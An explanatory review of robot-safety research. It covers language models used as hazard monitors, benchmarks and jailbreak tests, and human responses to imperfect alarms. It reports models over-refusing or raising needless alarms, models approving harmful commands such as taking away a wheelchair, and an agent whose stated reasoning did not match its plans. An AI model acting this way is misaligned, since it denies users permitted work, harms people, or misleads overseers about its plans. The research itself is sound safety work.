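A learned policy can finish its task and still do something dangerous along the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, cites tests in which policies that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes.

A distance sensor can catch some dangers, such as an arm about to knock over a pot. Other dangers depend on what the objects are. An arm that carries a phone to a bowl of water may ruin the phone even if its path is clear and every joint and camera is working normally. To catch this, an alarm needs the knowledge that water damages phones.

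Designers can write a rule or train a classifier to detect a phone near water. They would need another for a cup of milk above a power strip and another for a child beside a pill case, and they can only prepare for dangers they have thought of. To recognise other dangers, the alarm needs a component with general knowledge of objects, materials and people. The candidates available now are large language models and vision-language models, which learn from text and images on almost every subject. Researchers test these models by presenting scenes and asking what could go wrong or what the robot should do.

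### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has built a series of such tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used the original version to compare "constitutions", lists of written rules for a robot's model to follow. Automatic amendments raised one constitution's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

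The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses injury reports that about 100 US hospitals send to a national database. A language model turned the reports into 319 short written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model under test has to pick the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of the action and the severity that remains afterwards. Five people answered the same questions, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which these people disagreed too much.

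The benchmark also has 164 generated images, in which the model must point to objects that a robot may handle given its stated limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms. The last part of the benchmark is 287 generated videos of accidents, in which the model must name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. This moment is the end of the lead time.

Models available in September 2025 did well on text but worse on tests closer to a robot's work. Three leading models identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but accuracy on video was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Every model broke the stated limits in more than a third of the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last safe moment within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. Smaller models have the speed an alarm needs, but they generally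 scored lower.

In July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and supervises the policy that moves it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model locates key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic at the same time, a test of whether such a model refuses unsafe commands, judges correctly whether a task is possible and asks for a person when uncertain. These abilities are closer to an alarm's job than naming injuries is, but the announcement gives no scores for them.

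For Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November 2026, Google reported that safe task completion rose by 33% around obstacles and 43% around people, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell how often the robot is still unsafe. A 43% rise could take the safe completion rate from 20% to 29%, or from 65% to 93%.

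### Missed hazards and needless caution

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested whether sixteen models can recognise a hazard and choose how to respond to it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with safeguards. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counts as correct only if the type of response, the explanation of the risk and the proposed action are all correct.

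Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It chose the right type of response in 72.6% of the image tasks. When three experts relabelled a sample of those tasks, their majority vote matched the reference answer for 94% of the sample.

The table restates some of the results as the two errors an alarm can make. In a miss, the model proceeded when it should have refused, asked, added safeguards or called a person. In a false alarm, it did something other than proceed with a safe task. Each cell gives the figure for single images, then the figure for sequences.

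| Model | Fully correct | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1%; 61.5% | 4.6%; 3.4% | 49.2%; 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8%; 57.2% | 6.5%; 7.0% | 41.7%; 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5%; 52.8% | 5.2%; 10.2% | 47.0%; 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1%; 26.9% | 0.4%; 22.1% | 82.6%; 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3%; 13.1% | 64.7%; 23.2% | 1.9%; 47.4% |

On single images, these five models differ mainly in how readily they flag a task as dangerous. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B flags nearly everything and Qwen3.5-4B almost nothing. But if each model's judgments of safe and dangerous tasks follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two curves (d′) is about 1.7 standard deviations for all five, so they distinguish danger from safety about equally well. Some of the other eleven models do worse. For comparison, a monitor that catches 95% of dangers and flags 5% of safe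 cases has a d′ of 3.3. The five models differ more on the sequences, where d′ is about 2 for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but only 0.8 for Qwen3.5-4B.

If 1 in 1,000 of a robot's tasks were dangerous and Opus 5.5 performed as it did on single images, only about 1 in 500 of its warnings would be correct. The share would probably be higher in everyday use, because most moments in a home involve no hazard. In the benchmark, most images are used with several instructions, so a safe task often shares its image with a dangerous one.

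A model that identifies the danger may still not respond usefully. In sequences that called for safeguards, when GPT-6 Astra named the right risk and chose the right type of response, it still proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of cases. Opus 5.5 called a person for 22.2% of the failures that the robot could have fixed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover without help in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

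The images all come from a video generator, because staging such hazards would be unsafe. Models can also work out some of the answers from the wording of the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on the single-image tasks and 32.3% on the same tasks without the image.

### Hazards that appear during a task

Choosing an answer about a picture is easier than controlling a robot while the scene changes. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2026 by having them control a robot arm in RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In 17 tasks, something unexpected happens midway, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Other tasks contain a hazard from the start, or require the model to remember that a pan was on the heat earlier.

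The six models caused harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The lowest and highest rates probably come from different tests, since 9.06% matches 25 out of 276 (three runs of each simulated task) and 76.92% matches 10 out of 13. Some models also became overly cautious when real people stood near the physical robot, though they worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A false-alarm rate measured in simulation may therefore underestimate the rate in a real kitchen.

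*ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, respond to sudden events such as a knife falling or a wardrobe toppling. Each model saw about 0.6 seconds of video from each of 306 simulated scenes. The simulation then froze while the model chose a walking command and a path for the hands, which a simulated humanoid then carried out.

In scenes where the robot should have dodged, 35.9% of decisions broke a safety rule. Of these 392 errors, 253 were decisions to stay put, which would not protect a humanoid from a toppling wardrobe, for example. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had the best safety score (88.2%). The test can hardly measure false alarms, because doing nothing was the right answer in only 9 of the 306 scenes.

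### Keeping fallbacks open while a slow model works

A physical robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes the next move, a problem that disappears when a test pauses the simulation. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models steering a delivery robot along 36 simulated city routes, once with the simulation paused during computation and once with it running. On the busiest version of the routes, the robot reached its destination about as often either way (91.3% paused, 94.1% running). But with the simulation running, the share of trips without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip.

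About 84% of those collisions happened while the robot was waiting for the model's answer. These probably overstate the danger, because real people would often walk around a waiting robot and the simulator can count one long contact several times. Collisions while the robot was moving are better evidence. They nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4 per trip, as expected if the robot acts on an outdated picture, although the models also received different instructions about timing. Higher reasoning settings reduced these collisions slightly, to 5.9, but the longer waits raised the total to 62.

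Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed AESOP, a system for using a slow model on a moving robot, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*.

1. Before the robot enters service, a small language model converts descriptions of normal scenes into lists of numbers called embeddings. Similar scenes get similar numbers.
2. While the robot works, the same model converts the current scene. The anomaly score measures how much it differs from the most similar stored scenes. Computing the embedding takes about 0.03 seconds.
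3. If the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of normal scenes stay below, a larger language model receives a description of the scene. It either dismisses the anomaly as harmless or picks a fallback, such as landing a drone in a field or a parking lot.
4. Until the answer arrives, the robot makes only movements that keep every available fallback possible.

To achieve the last step, the planner calculates a path to each fallback and requires all the paths to begin with the same commands. If *K* is the longest time the answer can take, then for the drone

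*u*_field(*t*) = *u*_lot(*t*) for 0 ≤ *t* < *K*,

where *u* is the command at time *t* after the alarm. The drone can follow the shared part without knowing which fallback it will need. In practice it slows down and descends, which leaves more time to choose. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within *K* and the model of the drone's motion is correct.

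In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose when its planner allowed for the model's delay in responding. It did so in 23% of scenarios when the planner kept a fallback available but ignored the delay, and in 15% when the planner looked for a fallback only after detecting danger. This is strong evidence that a planner should allow for the delay, but the test didn't measure whether the model chose the right fallback, because a flight counted as a success even if the choice was wrong.

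The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 writing out its reasoning, it took 18.9 seconds on average, long enough for a drone at 2.5 metres per second to fly 47 metres. Skipping the written reasoning saves time but costs accuracy. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 caught 89% of the dangerous anomalies with written reasoning and 65% without it. (Sentinel's progress check has a similar delay.)

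AESOP's fast detector scores unfamiliarity, so it can miss dangers that involve only familiar objects. LEASH, the safety system that Zhu and colleagues built for their robot arm, checks every action for danger instead. Its fast component is a decision model, which outputs a safety score between 0 and 1 without writing any text. It reviews the instruction, then each proposed action, then each step the robot cannot undo, such as opening the gripper. The last check can save the cat in the laundry basket, because the cat arrives after the arm has started to move. When the score is too low, the slower model that plans the task must propose another action.

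Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, for these checks. It took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. With the decision model, harm fell for all six planning models, and four of them caused no harm in the physical tests. However, a model that completes 13 runs in a row without harm could still have a true harm rate of up to 21%, at 95% confidence.

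Other designs keep a quick controller running on the robot while a larger model computes. Xu and colleagues describe one such design, a navigation system called AsyncVLA. They also trained a small model with a fixed three-second delay so that it could learn to allow for the wait. It had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the same model without this training.

### Harmful instructions and context

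Refusing a harmful instruction is a different skill from noticing an unexpected hazard. Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham tested mainly refusal. They gave language models instructions for robots in everyday settings, such as helping someone in a kitchen. Some instructions involved injury, abuse or crime. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to Carnegie Mellon's announcement (Lindahl, 2025). The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user.

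The study is good evidence that builders could not rely on those models to refuse. But neither Lindahl nor King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) names the models, so the result cannot be applied to particular products, let alone those of late 2026. In EmbodiSafety, Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a task it should have refused, and GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 0.4% of such cases with single images and 1.3% with sequences. Some models built for robots did far worse. RoboBrain2.0-7B went ahead in 24.8% of cases with single images and 83.5% with sequences.

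DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026, measures resistance to disguised requests. News reports of the results differ. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives a safety rate of 98.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, while kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%. In both reports, Gemini 4 Argon scores much higher. These scores do not measure how well a model notices a hazard that no one mentioned.

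Alexander Robey and colleagues argue in an April 2026 *Science Robotics* article, summarised by Penn Engineering, that the safety training of chatbots does not carry over to robots. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever sends it, but a robot has to take its surroundings into account, since a reasonable request may be dangerous only because of what is in the room. Shutting down at preset limits worked when engineers could anticipate most risks, but they consider it insufficient for robots in homes and hospitals. They recommend explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages and training data about safety.

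The experiments give each recommendation some support. Amending a written constitution improved agreement with the ASIMOV benchmark, and LEASH's checks reduced harm. Training had mixed results. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples, its fully correct answers rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. But its false alarms on sequences also rose, from 47.4% to 71.9%, and it called for human help in 55.6% of the failures that the robot could have fixed, up from 7.1%.

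### Language models as monitors

The main reason to use a language model as a monitor is that it covers dangers nobody listed, which no other component does. The best models also miss few hazards in EmbodiSafety. But a language model responds too slowly to be used where the robot cannot wait safely, such as in the middle of a road.

The models are also inconsistent. The same model may work smoothly beside a simulated person but refuse to move beside a real one, or identify a risk correctly and then propose an action that does not address it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that discussed the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but did not account for them in its plans. An alarm that depends on what the model writes could therefore classify an unsafe plan as safe because the explanation sounds careful.

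Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports tests by the group Robocurve in which robots exceeded an accepted risk limit 27% of the time, and 88% of the time after researchers blurred the camera images. A monitor that uses the same camera as the robot's policy will share some of the policy's errors, so it might also fail when the images are blurred.

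Using a different company's model may not solve this. Li and colleagues included objects whose weight contradicts their appearance, such as a foam anvil and a steel apple. The only clue is how the objects move. None of the models' 280 decisions about these objects included any doubt about their material or weight, so a second model would not have corrected the first.

Google DeepMind does not present its models as safety devices. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume work once the area is clear, according to Hansen and Xu. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same function in an earlier model but adds that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause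 death, injury or property damage.

A robot that works near people therefore needs a presence sensor and a safety controller that function without the model. The model can still add restrictions, such as blocking a pour while a hand is under the spout. If it can never lift restrictions imposed by the other safeguards, the robot is no less safe when the model misses a hazard than it would be without the model, and a false alarm usually only causes a delay.

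## Experiments on how people respond to alarms

A presence sensor can stop a robot on its own, but many alarms from learned monitors call a person. That person may be busy, may have heard fifty false alarms that day, or may not have looked at the robot for an hour. The earlier comparison of slowing down with calling for help assumed that a call prevents 90% of the harm. The actual figure depends on how people respond to imperfect alarms, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly with students at simulated controls.

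### Compliance and reliance

In 2001 the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm, which is acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which is not checking for oneself while it is silent. A warehouse supervisor complies by turning to the camera feed whenever a robot raises an alarm, and relies on the alarm by doing paperwork the rest of the time.

Complying with an alarm makes sense if a large enough share of alarms are true. Bayes' rule gives this share. Relying on an alarm's silence makes sense if danger is seldom present at those times. Meyer therefore expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. After many false alarms, people respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, a loss of compliance known as the cry-wolf effect.

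If Meyer is right, the threshold also determines how the supervisor behaves. With a low threshold, the supervisor would work without checking the robot between alarms but respond slowly when one sounds. Raising the threshold would make the supervisor respond at once but keep glancing at the robot between alarms.

### Experiments with simulated drones

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone through nine missions while inspecting targets with its camera, searching for small camouflaged objects and watching gauges for failures. There were ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

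One group had no alarm for the gauges and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers called 60% reliable, because each made four errors over the ten failures. One made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made one false alarm and three misses. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
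|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures caught while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure, and even a poor alarm made them faster. But when a gauge failed while they were inspecting something, pilots whose alarm tended to give false alarms caught less than half as many failures as pilots with no alarm. After an alarm, they took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alarm. They also studied the gauges for about seven seconds longer before responding.

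Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges within 4 seconds of an alarm, as promptly as pilots with the perfect alarm. When the alarm was silent, they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did and found fewer camouflaged objects, although the difference in objects found could be due to chance.

Each group had about ten pilots, so the percentages are rough. The cry-wolf effect is still surprisingly large, because at least two thirds of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true. In the earlier example of a robot that meets danger in 1 of 1,000 episodes, only 2% of the alarms were true.

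*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two similar experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When the alarms were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse performance on the gauges, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

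One row of the table doesn't fit the prediction. Pilots in the false-alarm group spent twice as much of their time on the gauges as those with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm missed only one failure. They seem to have distrusted the alarm when it was silent as well as when it sounded.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 undergraduates keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while using mental arithmetic to work out whether a gauge had left its permitted range, which it did in 40 of 80 trials. One group's alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and another's gave 32 misses and no false alarms, so both were right in 60% of trials.

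False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, but misses did not affect compliance. Students took 0.37 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the system that missed failures and 0.41 seconds with a perfect alarm, but 1.69 seconds with the system that gave false alarms. The researchers measured reliance by the tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm, when a student who trusted that silence meant no failure could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. The error averaged 243 with the system that gave false alarms, 182 with the one that missed failures, and no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none.

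This is probably because people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm interrupts them and they soon find out it was false, while they may never discover a miss. Somebody who has checked 32 false alarms may decide that the system is bad, without realising that they can fully trust it when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found the same pattern in behaviour: misses did not affect compliance, but false alarms reduced reliance. The pattern did not appear in the participants' own estimates, so asking people how far they trust an alarm may not reveal it.

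Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses can be the better design choice. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their aircraft alert, pilots complied with it less but did better at their other task and judged the conflicts more accurately. The researchers concluded that the extra false alarms were justified because misses had serious consequences.

These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Dixon and colleagues compared an alarm that gave many false alarms with a perfect one, which isolates the effect of false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm's threshold, which removed six misses for every six false alarms it added. Designers face this trade-off. However, more than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on conflicting paths, so a lower threshold could not produce a large number of false alarms. When danger is rare,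 avoiding six misses may add thousands of false alarms.

### The reliability below which an alarm is worse than none

If an unreliable alarm can leave people worse off than no alarm, there should be a break-even level of reliability. The best-known estimate comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports that the synthesis put this level at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 75%.

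A stricter analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), combined 12 studies and found much more uncertainty. It estimated a break-even point of 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%, so on this evidence an alarm that is right half the time could be useful or harmful. It found no statistically reliable relationship between an alarm's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were true.

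Onnasch and colleagues tested alarms with reliability above and below 70%. They gave 65 students a simulated flight task. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that were 68.75% to 93.75% reliable and prone to missing problems. Every group with an alarm monitored the engine better than the group without one. With the least reliable alarm, the benefit was smaller, and monitoring the engine took more attention, at the expense of another task. The students did not suddenly get worse when reliability fell below 70%.

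For robots, the larger problem is how "reliability" is defined. It usually means the share of all cases in which the alarm is right, including those in which it is correctly silent. If 1 episode in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9% reliable by this measure. The monitor that catches 95% of dangers and flags 5% of safe episodes is 95% reliable. That is well above any estimate of the break-even point, even though 98% of its alarms are false.

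Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above the whole interval when they counted a large set of harmless aircraft pairs for which the tool correctly gave no alarm, and below the interval when they counted none of these pairs. A robot maker's claim that an alarm exceeds 70% reliability therefore means little unless the maker also explains which silent moments count.

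The synthesis also covers only tasks in which people could see the raw data themselves. Even then, people don't use an alarm as well as they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people tell signals from noise, but they cite earlier studies in which people with such aids fell well short of the best possible performance.

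### Letting people check the alarm

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied how people respond to alarms they can verify before acting. Across four experiments, 256 participants, mostly or entirely students, played the operator of a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of good containers. The researchers varied how common faults were so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

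In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, participants eventually responded to about 16% of all alarms. When 70% or more were true, they responded to almost all. Among the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, and another 16 responded to some and ignored others.

Ignoring the alarms was the better strategy for earning points, because a miss and a needless response each lost two points. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who responds to a random 30% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The same strategy would be dangerous beside a robot, where a miss can be much worse than a needless response. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it is worth responding even when only 2% of alarms are true.

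The second experiment added a button that showed the true state of the container. Using it took about 8 seconds, during which participants could not do their arithmetic. The button almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. None of the 80 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms when few were true. They checked most alarms instead, and when only 10% were true, they made the right decision about 98% of them.

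In the groups for which at most half the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 orders in the arithmetic task, 19% fewer than the 75 in the first experiment. Participants also became sensitive to missed faults. When a fault was present in 2% of silences, hardly anyone checked during silence, but when the rate was 7%, participants checked about 40% of the time.

Making the check slower hardly changed this. In the third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and only 3 of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, participants had a third task, and the group for whom 10% of alarms were true again ignored most alarms. Three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%.

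The fleet of 100 robots raises about 1,018 alarms a day. One operator would need 2.3 hours to check them at 8 seconds each, or about 4 hours at 14 seconds each. Either would fit into a shift, but a minute per check would take 17 hours. A robot with two thirds of a second before harm becomes unavoidable cannot wait even 8 seconds, so it has to reach a safe state before the operator checks the alarm.

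The button in these experiments also always gave the right answer, but a supervisor who checks a robot's alarm through the robot's own camera may see the same dark or blurred picture that caused the monitor's error.

People may also check less as they get used to an alarm. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 university students search pictures from a simulated surveillance drone for threats while steadying a cursor on another screen. An aid that gave alarms for threats was right in 80 of 100 trials. The students acted on 29% of alarms without checking in the first quarter of the experiment and 54% in the last quarter. The share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%.

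By then, most students had settled into a habit. Sixteen acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking, and fifteen did so for fewer than 10%. Twenty trusted more than 90% of silences, although the aid missed a threat in 11 of its 70 silences. Their threat detection did not improve over the experiment, but their steering did, because they spent more time on it. A designer who saw only the average response rate of 54% would miss these patterns, since hardly any students responded at close to that rate.

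### Alarms that state how likely danger is

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the monitor's score is barely over the threshold or far above it. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for "possible danger" and red for "probable danger". These levels could let a busy person answer red alarms at once and amber ones when there is time.

In the first of two experiments, Wickens and Colcombe tested two-level and three-level alerts on 12 student pilots. The three-level version said "traffic traffic" for borderline cases and "conflict conflict" for clear ones. It had no overall benefit. Pilots responded faster with it when their steering task was easy, but slower when the task was hard and they most needed help.

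One possible reason is that the three-level alert gave pilots an extra category to interpret, but its highest level was hardly more trustworthy than the two-level alert's warning. A "conflict" warning from the three-level alert was true 81% of the time (30 of 37), compared with 78% (36 of 46) for a warning from the two-level alert. Splitting a weak score into levels adds little if the levels don't differ much in how often they are right.

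The evidence for likelihood alarms is better when people have no other information. Manzey and colleagues cite work by two members of their own group in which such alarms significantly improved decisions under that condition. This fits their first experiment, in which people could not distinguish true alarms from false ones and many ignored both.

A simpler approach is to tell people in advance how often an alarm is right. In Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), people who had this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. The benefit is small, but providing the information takes almost no effort if the maker has measured it.

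A robot's likelihood alarm needs accurate probabilities, but most monitors produce scores that are not probabilities. Supervisors would learn to ignore an amber light that meant a 0.01% chance of danger on one day and 5% on another.

### Taking back control

In some systems the person has to take over the controls as well as judge the alarm. For example, a driver may have to take over steering from an automated car, or a remote operator may have to drive a stuck robot. Takeover time is the time from the request to take over until the person resumes control. In driving studies, researchers often stop timing when the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal, but the driver may not yet understand the situation and may even make the wrong movement.

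In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, busy drone pilots with a perfect alarm took 4.8 seconds to respond to a failed gauge, and they only had to report the failure, not steer around an obstacle. A car at 30 metres per second would travel about 145 metres in that time. With the alarm that often gave false alarms, the pilots took 23.3 seconds, in which the car would travel about 700 metres. These distances only illustrate the scale, because drivers are not drone pilots and a takeover request is harder to overlook than a gauge warning. They still show that an average takeover time is of little use without knowing what else the person was doing and how many false requests had come before.

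People become less attentive during a long, monotonous watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. One explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, even when nothing happens. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) concludes that the decrement may be a practical problem on surveillance missions in which one person supervises several drones, and suggests that designers consider motivation and stress as well as the display.

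Reliable automation can add to the problem because it gives people little reason to check for failures. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which participants monitored simulated aircraft displays over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. The alarm was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. People with the more reliable alarms caught fewer of the failures the alarms missed and took longer to notice them, and practice didn't help.

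Onnasch and colleagues point out that people and alarms together still usually catch more failures when the alarm is more reliable, because the alarm's hits outweigh the person's lapses. But multiplying the two miss rates can underestimate how many dangers the pair misses, because people may watch less closely when the alarm is good. If an alarm misses 1% of dangers and an attentive person misses 10%, the pair would miss 0.1% if the two were independent. If the person stops watching because the alarm is so good, and then misses 80% of what the alarm misses, the pair misses 0.8%, eight times as much.

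People are bad at watching an automated car for hours and then intervening within a second or two, which was the job of the safety driver in an Uber test car before a fatal crash in 2018. A robot therefore needs a fallback that keeps everyone safe until a person takes over, even if that person is slow or never responds.

### Robots that learn when to ask for help

A more recent approach makes the robot more selective about when it interrupts. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained such a system on records from 134 simulated exploration runs. Such robots usually use a fixed threshold to decide when to ask for help. In their version of this rule, the robot asks if it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds.

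Their learned system instead uses the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. In training, the system received a reward when a request for help led to progress and a penalty when the robot would have freed itself anyway. It mostly requests help when the robot is unlikely to get further by itself and a person is likely to help.

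Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one with each kind of alert and one with no alerts. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its pictures.

| | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
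| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned requests interrupted people 37% less often than the fixed threshold, and the robot explored 14% more ground. The differences in recovery time and trust could be due to chance. Each person tried all three versions, so differences between people cannot explain the results, and the sample of twenty is more informative than if each person had tried only one.

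This is good evidence that a robot can ask for help less often and get more useful help, but the requests concerned a stuck robot rather than a dangerous one. The training reward counted explored area and contained no term for harm. A system trained this way learns not to ask when a person probably can't improve its progress, but a robot about to hurt somebody would have to stop even then. Learned requests can therefore reduce routine interruptions, which may protect people's response to serious ones, but whether a safety alarm sounds should not depend on them.

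Trust scores barely changed while performance and workload improved, so supervisors' stated trust is a poor measure of whether an alarm helps them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people liked the fixed-threshold alarm because it went off for reasons they could see, such as the robot standing still.

Trust also changes during use, and often unevenly. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, collected trust ratings from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors chose how widely the robots spread out, since a wide formation searched faster but a narrow one detected survivors more reliably. In simplified form, the researchers' model is

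new trust = *a* × old trust + *b* × performance + *c*,

with one set of constants for good performance and another for poor performance. Earlier models used the same constants for both, so they could not describe a person who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly.

That difference has a large effect when alarms are often false. Suppose each false alarm lowers a supervisor's trust by 5 points and each true one raises it by 1. Trust then stays level only if five alarms in six are true. If only 2% are true, as in the earlier example, it falls steadily. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to individuals, to groups of similar people and to everyone together. They suggest that a robot's interface could use the group version to estimate a supervisor's trust without constantly asking. If the interface detected falling trust, it could show more evidence with its next alarm. It should not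 simply try to raise trust, because a supervisor is right to distrust an alarm that is usually false.

### From students to trained operators

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had used the alarm for an hour or two and risked losing only a few points or dollars. Dangers were also very common. In the test by Dixon and colleagues, half of the trials contained a failure, and even the least trustworthy alarm that Manzey and colleagues studied was true 10% of the time. By contrast, a supervisor of reliable robots might find that only one alarm in fifty is true and see no serious danger for months.

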